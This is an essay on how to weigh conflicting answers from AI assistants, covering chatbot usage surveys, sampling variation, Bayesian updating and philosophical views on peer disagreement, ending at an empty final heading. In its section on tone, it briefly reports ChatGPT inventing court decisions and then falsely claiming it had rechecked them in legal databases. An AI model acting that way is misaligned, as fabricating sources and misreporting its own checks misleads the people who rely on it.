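# How to Reason When AI Advisors Give Conflicting Answers

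## How two AI advisors come to give conflicting answers

A person who asks two AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the same question will sometimes get answers that cannot both be right. For example, a lender offers to lower a home buyer's mortgage payment by $80 a month in exchange for a one-off fee of $4,000 now. The buyer describes the offer to two assistants and asks whether to pay the fee, and one says yes while the other says no.

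People faced conflicting advice long before AI. Patients get contradictory opinions from two doctors, courts hear opposing expert witnesses, and philosophers have argued for decades about how confident a person should remain when someone equally competent disagrees. AI mostly changes the price and supply of advice. A second opinion costs almost nothing, and a user can ask the same advisor the same question fifty times and may find that the fiftieth answer contradicts the first.

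### How many people consult several systems

Using more than one assistant is common, though how common depends heavily on what one counts. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. Pew Research Center (2026) reported from the same survey that 49% use chatbots at all. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, with smaller shares for four others. The seven shares add up to 116% of adults, so the average chatbot user has some experience with between two and three of the seven chatbots.

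Regular use of several chatbots is much rarer. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted only apps that a US user opened at least five times within a month. By that measure, 86% of users in the second quarter of 2026 relied on one chatbot app, 11% on two and 3% on three or more. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier Apptopia figure of one in five using several. By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more platforms in the previous six months. Its participants came mainly from Reddit communities about AI and productivity software, so the figure describes enthusiasts.

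All of these numbers are for people who use several systems, a wider group than people who put the same question to several. Someone who uses one assistant for email and another for code may never see them disagree. None of the surveys included a question about deliberate cross-checking.

Some products now send the same request to several models, so users encounter disagreements even when they aren't looking for them. Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant that writes research reports, gained a mode called Council in March 2026, in which a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI each write a complete report on the same request. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), another model then compares the two reports and summarises where they agree and diverge. Microsoft offers Council only to members of its early-access programme. *More Isn't Always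 Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes another product, TeamAI, which sends one prompt to several models and shows their outputs side by side.

### Where the conflict comes from

A bare yes and a bare no give no hint of why they differ. There are at least six possibilities:

- The advisors read the question differently. For "the largest city in the United States", one answers New York, by population, and the other Sitka, Alaska, by area.
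- They fill a gap in the question with different assumptions. Working out how much a person should save each month, one assumes retirement at 62 and the other at 70.
- They retrieved different evidence. On whether a traveller needs a visa, one found the embassy's current page and the other a page that predates a change in the rules.
- They weigh values differently. On whether to take a better-paid job in a distant city, one gives more weight to income and the other to living near family.
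- One of them has made an error. In a conversion from pounds to kilograms, one puts the decimal point in the wrong place.
- The difference is random variation between runs of the same model. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, report that ChatGPT, given the question of which country has the highest life expectancy, sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong.

The cause of a conflict matters because it affects whether either advisor is wrong. New York and Sitka are correct answers to different questions, and the conflict disappears once the user says which question they meant. The two savings plans may also both be sound, each for a different retirement. The advisors who disagree about the distant job may not have missed any facts. The advisor with the outdated page may have reasoned well and still give advice that gets the traveller turned back at the border. Only the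 misplaced decimal point is a failure of reasoning in the ordinary sense.

A conflict can also have more than one cause. A long answer about a mortgage may rest on a guess about the borrower's plans and also contain an arithmetic error, but the user sees only the conclusion. To settle such a conflict, the user has to find the sub-question on which the two answers disagree, usually called a crux.

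Two competent AI systems often give different answers. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to developers training models on different data with different algorithms, which gives the models distinct strengths and biases. The announcement of Council similarly says that each model's report may contain facts, citations and framings that the other overlooks or weighs differently.

Much of what looks like disagreement is only a difference in wording. Lee and colleagues took 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions, and put each one to ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version, in September 2023) twice. They followed one reply with a paraphrase of the question and the other by asking whether the answer was correct. This gave them 60 pairs of responses, which they sorted by how the responses in each pair differed. In some pairs the main answers conflicted. In others the main answer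 was the same, but the supporting details differed in number or content, or one response covered a detail at greater length. The most frequent difference was paraphrase, where both responses gave the same answer and details in different words. The model is long out of date, so these findings don't show how often current systems conflict, but the categories are still useful. A user comparing two long reports should first check whether the main answers differ.

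### Why a model contradicts itself

Random variation is the least familiar item on the list, since few human advisors change their answers for no reason when asked again. It comes from how language models produce text. A model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that, after the question about life expectancy, the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.6 and "Hong Kong" 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The answer will then begin with "Hong Kong" four times in ten.

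Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so once the model has drawn "Hong Kong", it will probably continue with sentences that support that answer. Lee and colleagues observed that ChatGPT generally gave its main answer first and the supporting details afterwards. Details that come after the answer are not an independent check on it, because the model generated them to fit it. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, but an early draw can still change that reasoning.

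A rollout is one complete run of a model on a prompt. If a model answers yes in a share *p* of its rollouts and no in the rest, two rollouts contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a model that leans clearly toward yes, with *p* = 0.7, this probability is 42%. Even at *p* = 0.95, it is nearly 10%. Developers can remove most of this variation by setting the software to always choose the most likely token, but the most likely answer may be wrong.

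So the home buyer's yes and no could reflect a stable difference between the two models, or both models' answers could vary each time the question is asked. Repeating the question in fresh conversations helps to tell these apart. If each model were equally likely to answer yes or no, the chance of five yeses in a row from the first and five noes in a row from the second would be 1 in 1,024. A three-to-two split from either model would mean that its original answer deserved little weight.

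The conversation has to be fresh because the model's answer depends on the earlier turns as well as the latest question. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus gives an example from his own field. He asked ChatGPT (again the 3.5 version) about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use, and it replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, and then about the thesis, it produced several paragraphs, often badly wrong. One version credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though Popper and Lewis are not in the name. Magnus adds that companies adjust their models between sessions, so an answer can change even when the user has changed nothing.

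### Why tone and fluency are poor guides

Sounding like an expert is a poor reason to trust one AI's answer over another's. It is a more reasonable guide with people. As Magnus explains, someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually picks up some physics along the way, so command of the language is an imperfect sign of command of the subject. Language models, however, are trained in a way that makes them good at producing text that resembles expert text, even when the answer is false. Confident wording is also unreliable. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm that the decisions existed, it claimed to have looked them up again in legal databases, which it had no way to consult.

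Magnus also makes the stronger claim that a chatbot has a model only of discourse, not of the world, and so could not be an authority on anything. That claim is based on systems from the ChatGPT 3.5 era and fits current systems poorly. Researcher, for example, retrieves and cites sources. The narrower point about style still holds because it does not depend on the stronger claim. A model's answer will read equally well whether it is based on the current visa rules or the old ones.

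Many users rely on tone anyway. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security company's survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, found that 35.5% of users say they rarely or never check responses that sound confident.

### Credence, Bayes' rule and calibration

To say how far an answer should move the buyer, it helps to have numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose that before asking anyone, the buyer has a credence of 0.4 that paying the fee is the better choice. In odds, that is 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a piece of evidence comes in:

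new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose each assistant answers questions of this kind correctly 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A yes from the first is then four times as probable if paying is better (0.8) as it is if paying is worse (0.2), so the odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a credence of about 0.73. The second assistant then answers no, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so the odds return to 2:3. Two equally reliable advisors who contradict each other therefore leave the buyer at the starting credence of 0.4, not at 0.5.

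If the second assistant is right 90% of the time, its "no" has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, and the buyer ends at about 0.23. This assumes that the two assistants' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for language models. The same rule applies to tone. If wrong answers sound as assured as right ones, an assured tone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the buyer's estimate.

The 80% is the least reliable part of the calculation. An advisor that answers only yes or no doesn't provide such a number, and one that does may give the wrong number. A source is *calibrated* if its stated credences match the frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 0.8 are true. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated source may still know little. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't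 help anyone tell which days will be wet.

Magnus uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean testing a source on matters you already know and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. Most people do this with ordinary sources, and it works because it would be an odd coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. The test can fail with a chatbot because ChatGPT could give quite a good account of inductive risk and a hopeless account of the neighbouring thesis in the same conversation. A chatbot's accuracy on one topic may therefore be a poor estimate of its accuracy on the next.

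A loan document that shows the payment with and without the fee is evidence about the question, while an assistant's hit rate is evidence about the reasoner. Learning that an assistant got three of its last ten loan calculations wrong has no bearing on this mortgage, but it changes how much that assistant's answer should count. Philosophers call evidence about how well you yourself have reasoned *higher-order evidence*.

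A single answer can be evidence both about the question and about your own reasoning. Suppose the buyer had already worked through the offer on paper and concluded, with a credence of 0.9, that the fee was worth paying. If an assistant then says no, its answer is some evidence about the fee and also a sign that the buyer may have made a mistake. The buyer rechecks the figures and finds nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether that sign should still count for anything.

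## The conciliationist view: move toward an equal who disagrees

*Conciliationism* is the view that learning a peer disrees with you requires you to move your credence toward the peer's, often by a great deal. Suppose the home buyer has good reason to think the assistant is as reliable as they are at this kind of calculation, and the assistant is as confident that the answer is no as the buyer was that it is yes. The buyer should then drop from 0.9 to about 0.5. This holds even if the buyer's arithmetic was right, which opponents find the hardest part to accept.

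### Who counts as a peer

Many philosophers define peers by their abilities. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes them as people with roughly equal access to the evidence and comparable intellectual resources, such as thoroughness and freedom from bias. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a definition that is easier to use. You count someone as an *epistemic peer* about a claim if, before judging it, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement about it. A friend can be as clever, honest and well informed as you and still fail this test if you would expect the friend to be the one who was mistaken.

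The words "in the event of a disagreement" matter in Elga's definition of a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks that Taylor, who knows the same facts about the scientific consensus, is equally likely to judge the question correctly. If Taylor denied that it was happening, this person would be over 95% confident that Taylor was the one in error. So Taylor is an equal in general reliability but not a peer in Elga's sense. Janice and Danny, two students in the same article, are peers in both senses. When their answers to maths problems have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither of them 20%.

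Peerhood also varies by topic. Elga notes that you might count someone as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Magnus's experience with ChatGPT suggests that the topics may have to be very narrow for a chatbot.

### The restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) introduced the example that most later writers use, and a fuller version followed in 2009. You and a friend have dined together for years. You always add a 20% tip, split the bill, and each work out the shares in your head. When your answers differed, you checked with a calculator, and each of you was right equally often. Tonight you get $43 and feel quite sure of it, but your friend gets $45. Neither of you has had more wine or seems more tired. Many people agree that you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. If your record together looked like Janice and Danny's, you would assign a probability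 of 0.4 to each answer and 0.2 to some third figure.

The argument behind this verdict has five steps:

1. Before the bill came, you had good reason to think that if you and your friend disagreed, each of you would be equally likely to be right (peerhood).
2. Apart from the two answers and the reasoning that produced them, nothing about tonight favours either of you (symmetry).
3. You must judge your friend's reliability without using the reasoning under dispute (the *Independence principle*, which has nothing to do with statistical independence).
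4. So you should think your friend's answer as likely to be right as yours.
5. Your credence in $43 should match how likely you think it is that you got the sum right, so it has to fall.

Most of the controversy is about the Independence principle. Without it, you could accept that your friend is generally as good as you but say that tonight is an exception, since the shares are $43 and your friend said $45. Christensen objects in *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009) that this begs the question, because your only reason for calling tonight an exception is the calculation in dispute.

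Some philosophers reject the last step, though it looks trivial. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) treats it as a separate claim that evidence about your reliability bears on what you should believe about the question itself. Someone who accepted step 4 but rejected step 5 would be nearly certain that the answer is $43 while thinking the calculation behind it had at most a 50% chance of being right.

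Justin uses an example of two copy-editors to explain why an actual disagreement should move you even if you already knew you might be wrong. The editors count the mistakes in the same articles. On 80% of articles they agree and are right, on 10% they agree and are wrong, and on 10% they disagree, with each right half the time. Before comparing notes, each editor has an 85% chance of being right (the 80% plus half of the last 10%), which already accounts for the possibility that they disagree. If they then find that their counts differ, they know the article is in the last group, where each has a 50% chance of being right.

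### The case against trusting yourself more

Elga calls this position the *equal weight view*. In the main argument for it, you think Horse A won a race, and a friend whom you consider an equally good judge thinks Horse B won. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you are right, you would have some evidence that you judge races better than your friend, even though you have learned only that you disagreed.

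The absurdity grows as disagreements accumulate. Suppose you and your friend judge a long series of races, never learn the official results, and compare notes. If you may be 70% confident that you are right in each disagreement, then after 20 disagreements you should be about 95% sure that you were right in most of them, and after 100 you should be practically certain. You would have concluded that you are the better judge without checking any results. Elga adds that this would be absurd even if you really had judged the races better, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence that you did.

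In Elga's full statement of the equal weight view, your credence that you are right should match the credence you would have had beforehand if you had known the circumstances of the disagreement, so it need not be 50%. Suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have said in advance that when you disagree in such heat, the friend is the mistaken one 80% of the time. Then if you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that the mistake is the friend's. The same reasoning applies to absurd answers. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can favour your own figure, because you would have said beforehand that an answer that struck you as crazy was probably wrong.

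In a harder case, you do the sum on paper, check it, do it another way, and then run it several times on a calculator you trust. You get $43 every time. Your friend, who was also using pen and calculator, reports getting $45 every time. Most people would hardly change their minds. Critics such as Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey conclude that the Independence principle is false, since the only evidence that something is wrong with your friend is the answer $45. Christensen replies that you can justify staying confident without relying on the figure $43. Two people who really checked that carefully would almost never get different results, so one of you is probably joking, lying or impaired. You can rule this out much more firmly for yourself than for your friend.

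I find no such escape for a hasty calculation, and the home buyer is in between.

The buyer knows they rechecked the figures and usually can't tell whether the assistant did. That, unlike the feeling that the sum is right, is a legitimate reason to move less than halfway toward the assistant's answer.

### How far to move

The obvious way to give two credences equal weight is to average them, or "split the difference". In Croce's example, a couple disagree about whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy. One has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.4, so both move to 0.6.

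Averaging gives the wrong result when two people favor the same answer. Christensen imagines a doctor who has a credence of 0.97 that a certain dose is right and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 0.96. The average is 0.965, so averaging would make the doctor less confident after learning that a colleague agrees, when the doctor should clearly become more confident.

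Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying instead. If your credence is *p* and your peer's is *q*, both of you should move to:

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

| Your credence | Peer's credence | Average | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
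| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

The formula is simpler in odds, because you multiply your odds by your peer's. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so two peers at 0.8 reach 16 to 1, or about 0.94. This is Bayes' rule with the peer's odds as the likelihood ratio. It assumes that a peer is four times as likely to report 0.8 when the claim is true as when it is false, and that a report of 0.5 carries no information. Both rules give the two opinions equal weight, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the result.

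Multiplying also gives the same result regardless of the order in which you meet your peers. Suppose you start at 0.3 and meet peers at 0.5 and 0.8. If you average with each as you meet them, you end at 0.6 or at 0.525, depending on whom you meet first. The multiplicative rule gives 0.63 in either order.

The appropriate rule depends on what the peer's opinion adds to what you already have. Multiplying suits peers with separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a proof by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. Multiplying also suits the restaurant bill case, where the friends have the same evidence, because the bill determines the answer and one friend's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

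If the peer's opinion only repeats what you knew, averaging gives the better answer. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California who are planning a beach day and all know that 80% of days there are sunny. A friend who reports 0.8 has told you nothing new, so you should stay at 0.8, which is the average. The multiplicative rule would give 0.94 because it counts the climate twice. Dividing by the odds that everyone started from corrects this. Two friends at 0.8 then get odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 4, which is still 4 to 1. If both have since looked at separate forecasts and reached 0.9, they get odds of 9 × 9 ÷ 4, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

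Cases where people share evidence but are unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion fall between these cases. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data. Each thinks the data support rain to a degree of either 0.6 or 0.4 and is 75% confident that it is 0.6, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they learn that they agree, they become more confident that the right figure is 0.6, and their credence in rain rises to 0.58. It could not reasonably rise above 0.6, however many colleagues agreed.

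Peers who have influenced each other should each get less weight. Christensen points out that 117 people who independently reject a claim are a serious challenge to the four who accept it, but a much weaker one if 116 of them relied on the judgment of the remaining one. Easwaran and colleagues can handle the simplest case, in which two peers have conferred and now hold the same opinion, by giving each half weight. They leave open how to set the weights when the peers' errors are only partly correlated.

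### Scepticism about contested questions

Thoughtful, informed people disagree about most political and philosophical questions. If they are all peers, conciliationism seems to require giving up nearly every conviction on these questions, which Elga calls "spinelessness".

Elga replies that people have fewer peers on these questions than they think. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and they have also disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth was usually wrong about those related issues, so even before they discuss abortion, she considers Beth less likely than herself to get it right. Ann can't very well set all these issues aside when judging Beth's reliability, because too little of her own outlook would remain for her to judge by. Multiplication is different, because she can judge a friend's record at arithmetic without relying on her own answer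 to the disputed problem.

This helps less than it might. Christensen notes that Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and may think those qualities are what lead people to correct answers. Weintraub (2023) adds in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* that many philosophers who disagree share most of their background assumptions and can judge each other's competence well enough. Elga concedes that the view requires much more deference than most people show.

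Croce and Christensen differ on how to respond to disagreement when you have no independent information about the other person. Croce thinks it reasonable to treat that person as a peer. Christensen, worried about a challenger who disputes virtually everything you believe, sketches a policy on which you need to conciliate only as far as you have strong positive reason to think the other person reliable. If an AI assistant confidently disagrees with a confident first-time user, the user should lower their confidence to about 0.5 on Croce's policy but need hardly change it on Christensen's. Christensen's policy seems better here, since the user can easily test the assistant on similar questions before giving its answer that much weight.

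### The charge of ignoring the original evidence

Thomas Kelly, the best-known critic of the equal weight view, objects that it makes the evidence irrelevant. In Christensen's version of his example, Rita and Wayne are equally reliable and study the same evidence, which supports a claim to degree 0.8. Rita arrives at 0.8 and Wayne at 0.2. After learning that they disagree, both move to 0.5. It seems odd to call them equally rational now, since only Rita read the evidence correctly. Two people who started at 0.2 and 0.4 would settle on 0.3, whatever the evidence supported. Kelly concludes that someone who reasoned well should move less toward the other person's view.

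Christensen answers that conciliationism concerns only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Responding well to it doesn't repair earlier mistakes, so Wayne's 0.5 is still not fully rational, and the original evidence gives him a further reason to move up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a parallel. Jack hears a bump in the night and, despite owning three cats and two dogs, decides there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. He reasons correctly from his belief that there is an intruder, but that belief is still unreasonable.

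The reply succeeds, but it makes the view more modest. Two advisors who have misread the same loan document can compromise exactly as the view recommends and still be wrong. The friends in the restaurant could have done better by using a calculator.

### When peers dispute conciliationism itself

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson observes, and able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its supporters should lose confidence in it. Elga came to think that this made the view inconsistent. If you and a peer disagree about both a claim and conciliationism, the view requires you to split the difference on the claim but also to take seriously a rival rule that forbids doing so. In a 2010 paper, he therefore exempted the view from its own demands, arguing that any fundamental rule of reasoning must be dogmatic about its own correctness.

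Weintraub thinks the exemption fails. She argues that people should conciliate because they make mistakes in reasoning, and they are no less prone to mistakes when the topic is disagreement. She would instead apply the view to itself first, just as a driver who doubts the brakes should check them before setting off.

She uses a calculation by Matt Weiner to show that this process has a stable end point. Suppose a conciliationist who is certain of the view meets one peer who is certain that nobody should ever budge. Let *c* be the conciliationist's final credence in conciliationism. If conciliationism is right, the correct response is to move halfway, to ½. If the peer is right, it is to stay at 1. Weighting the two by their credences gives:

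*c* = *c* × ½ + (1 − *c*) × 1

The solution is *c* = ⅔, which may be high enough to count as believing conciliationism. A conciliationist who starts with a more realistic credence of 0.8 ends at 0.57. Weintraub thinks this also helps with the scepticism problem. If someone with a credence of ⅔ in conciliationism is certain of another claim and meets a peer who is certain of the opposite, their credence in that claim should fall only to ⅔ instead of ½.

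Oddly, if we extend the same equation to many stubborn peers and replace the halfway point with the group average, the final credence never drops below ½, however many peers there are. Yet Elga holds that if 99 arithmetical peers independently reached a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs.

Christensen argues more modestly that almost any sensible rule can undermine itself in some circumstances. One such rule is that you should lose confidence in a casual ten-minute opinion if many better-informed people have studied the matter and unanimously disagree. If such people all rejected this rule, following it would require you to doubt it, but that possibility is no reason to think the rule false now. Conciliationism, however, actually faces such circumstances. Christensen judged in 2009 that opinion on the view was split roughly evenly, and accepted that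 its supporters should not be confident that it is correct.

In 2024 Jonathan Dixon took the objection further, arguing that there was "no hope" for conciliationism. If peers who disagree should suspend belief, then they should suspend belief in conciliationism, because they disagree about that too. He argued that any defence would fail in the same way, because it would rest on premises that other peers dispute.

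Justin replies that this argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If belief is instead measured in credences, disagreement need not lead to suspending judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of ten peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have 0.1. The average is 0.66, so a supporter who adopts it still thinks the view more likely true than false. The same reasoning applies to any disputed premise in its defence. Conciliationism can therefore survive disagreement about itself, but whether it does depends on how opinion is actually distributed. An even split like the one Christensen described would leave the supporter's credence near 0.5.

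Justin concludes that if evidence about your reliability should change your beliefs about the question itself, conciliationism probably follows. Philosophers have not settled whether such evidence should change those beliefs.

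## The steadfast view: hold your position when your reasoning was sound

On the *steadfast view*, you may sometimes keep your credence unchanged even when a peer disagrees. Philosophers have defended this view for different reasons, and some of their arguments support only the weaker conclusion that you should move less than halfway toward your peer's credence.

### The right-reasons view

Kelly, who objected that the equal weight view makes the evidence irrelevant, first defended a stronger position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006). He argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement is not in itself a reason to change your mind. On this *right-reasons view*, what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If you read the evidence correctly, you may keep your belief, and the peer who misread it should adopt yours.

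In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, you have the original evidence before the disagreement. Afterwards, you also know that you, a competent judge, concluded yes and that an equally competent judge concluded no. Those two facts cancel out, leaving the original evidence, which supports exactly what it did before. Kelly also thought that counting people's opinions in addition to the evidence behind them would count that evidence twice.

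Neither step is secure. A jury learns something from a forensic expert's reading of the lab results that it wouldn't learn from the raw results alone, so an opinion can add to the evidence behind it. You also knew your own opinion before you met your peer, so the peer's opinion is the only new evidence, and it counts against your view.

Kelly has a better answer to the charge that it is arbitrary to favour yourself over a friend who is your equal. He replies that people of equal ability don't perform equally well on every occasion, just as two chess players of equal skill don't always draw. If your friend has misjudged the evidence tonight, that is a relevant difference between you.

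### The total evidence view

Kelly later gave up the right-reasons view because of cases like this one from *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011). A mathematician, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. A respected colleague studies the proof with great care and declares it unsound. So do a second, a third and a fourth, each working independently, and eventually the whole profession. The proof is sound, but it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain of it. The first colleague's verdict must then count for something too, because if each verdict left the mathematician exactly as confident as before, all of them together would as well.

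On Kelly's *total evidence view*, the original evidence and the disagreement both count. He now thinks that two opposed opinions of equal strength increase the share of your total evidence that favours suspending judgment, rather than cancelling out. If the original evidence strongly supports a claim and two peers are split, the reasonable credence is above 0.5 but below what the original evidence alone would support, though Kelly gives no formula for how far below. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more, until his advice is practically the same as the equal weight view's.

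Kelly also answers Elga's argument about the long series of races. The argument works against someone who is 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, but Kelly doesn't recommend any fixed percentage. He accepts that your disagreements with someone can sometimes be enough reason to stop regarding them as a peer. Suppose a fellow student seems sensible at the first seminar but then spends the term defending flimsy arguments and failing to answer objections. You may reasonably conclude that this student isn't your peer, provided the arguments really were flimsy. Many users probably form their opinion of an AI assistant in much the same way.

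Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, explains why you should not treat the two opinions alike. If you take part in a drug trial and have a 50% chance of having swallowed a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, you should doubt your answer to an algebra problem. But your pill gives nobody else working on the problem a reason to doubt their answer. Evidence of a reasoning error matters most to the person whose reasoning it concerns. Your friend's answer can therefore serve as a check on yours in a way that your answer can't. Christensen grants that a bystander who read the evidence correctly, and then saw one peer agree and another disagree, should reach roughly the conclusion Kelly describes, but he denies that this holds for the two peers themselves.

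### Private insight, self-trust and permissivism

Three other arguments don't depend on who read the evidence correctly. In the first, Peter van Inwagen suggests that you may have an insight you can't put into words, in which case your peer lacks some of your evidence. Richard Feldman replies with an example: two people with good eyesight look out of the same window, and one sees the dean in the courtyard while the other sees nobody there. Neither can share their visual experience, yet both should lose confidence. Private evidence favours you only if you have reason to think yours is better than your peer's.

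Richard Foley and Ralph Wedgwood appeal to self-trust. You have to use your own faculties to weigh anything, including your peer's reliability, so it seems rational to give them some special trust. But a beginner also has to use their own faculties to weigh an expert's reliability, and beginners should usually defer to experts.

According to *permissivism*, the same evidence can support more than one rational credence. Kelly imagines that you and a peer have the same evidence, that your credence is 0.7 and your peer's is slightly lower, and that each of you has recognised all along that the other's credence would also be reasonable. Neither of you then seems to have a reason to change your credence when you meet. Opponents defend the *uniqueness thesis*, the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in a claim. Kelly points out that this would require a single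 correct set of starting probabilities, an idea that even strict Bayesians tend to reject.

I accept permissivism for small differences like this one, but it helps much less when someone at 0.9 meets a peer at 0.1. Even if both are reasonable, they can't both be close to the truth, and each has learned that careful reasoning from this evidence can lead to the opposite conclusion.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends standing firm for a different reason, that inquiry needs people who do. A palaeontologist who gave up every disputed claim would have few premises left to work with. According to *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, experiments support part of her argument, since groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups in which someone only played devil's advocate. But Elgin defends *acceptance*, a willingness to use a claim as a premise in research, so a scientist could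 keep working from a theory while privately giving it a credence of 0.5.

### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey agrees with conciliationists about the ordinary restaurant bill but thinks we should respond differently in some other cases. In her example, she is counting how many colleagues will attend a conference and remarks that two and two make four. Harry, a colleague of six years, replies that they don't. She sees no reason to become less sure of the sum.

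On Lackey's *justificationist view*, how much you should revise your belief depends on how well justified it was before the disagreement. If it was very well justified, the disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong with your peer. What Lackey calls personal information also lets you rule out a joke or a lapse more firmly for yourself than for Harry, as with the two carefully checked bills.

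A lottery case from Christensen shows that strong justification isn't always enough to justify holding your position. Your friend has one of a million tickets, and its entry number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add them up and the total doesn't match the winning number, so you are almost certain that the ticket lost. Your friend does the same sum and shouts, "I won!" You shouldn't dismiss your friend's answer. Most of your confidence came from the long odds, which your friend knew about too, and the rest came from an addition that either of you could have got wrong.

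### The two restaurant bills

In the extreme version of the restaurant case, you calculate that each person owes $43, but the same friend, with the same good record, says $450, which is more than the whole bill. The correct share is $43 in both versions.

| View | Friend says $45 | Friend says $450 |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Keep your confidence in $43 | Keep it |
| Total evidence | Lose some confidence | Keep nearly all of it |
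| Private insight | No reason to stand firm, since you both have the bill | Adds nothing, since the bill is public |
| Self-trust | You may favour $43 | You may favour $43, but your friend may favour $450 |
| Permissivism | Doesn't apply, since the bill supports one answer | Doesn't apply |
| Justificationist | Become about as confident in $45 as in $43 | Keep your confidence in $43 |
| Equal weight | Become about as confident in $45 as in $43 | Keep nearly all of it |

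The $45 case is the main problem for the right-reasons view. Christensen notes that even opponents of conciliationism usually concede that you should become much less confident in $43. The case is also awkward for the total evidence view. The total, the tip and the number of diners determine the answer, so your original evidence is about as strong as the mathematician's proof. To explain why you should lose so much confidence, Kelly would have to say that quick mental arithmetic gives you only a weak grasp of what that evidence supports.

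Both sides agree that you shouldn't take your friend's answer of $450 seriously, but they explain why differently. Kelly thinks the bill itself is such strong evidence against $450 that your friend's opinion hardly matters. Conciliationists say, as they do when the friend answers $280 for a modest dinner, that you would have discounted such an absurd answer in advance, so your friend was never your peer for disagreements of this kind. Kelly thinks it is a problem for the equal weight view that someone with an excellent record can give an absurd answer.

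I don't think the $450 case decides between the two views. The Independence principle allows you to reject $450, because you don't need the division that gave you $43 to see that $450 is more than the whole bill. The $45 case is a better test, because there your only reason to reject your friend's answer is the disputed calculation.

### When the person who is wrong also stands firm

The friend who got $45 can also read Kelly, agree completely, and conclude that you made the mistake. Bad reasoning often feels exactly like good reasoning, and the feeling can persist even after proof that it is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured both.

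Kelly accepts all this and says it is difficult to work out what a body of evidence supports. But he replies that a norm can be correct even if people often can't tell whether they are following it. His reply is fair, though limited. The rule against drunk driving, for example, is a good one even though drunk drivers often feel fit to drive.

But the police enforce that rule with a breath test, which doesn't depend on the driver's judgment. The right-reasons view defines which of two people is rational but gives neither of them such a test. Conciliationists face some of the same difficulty, because you can also be wrong about who your peers are, but you can look up a track record.

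### When a user disagrees with an AI system

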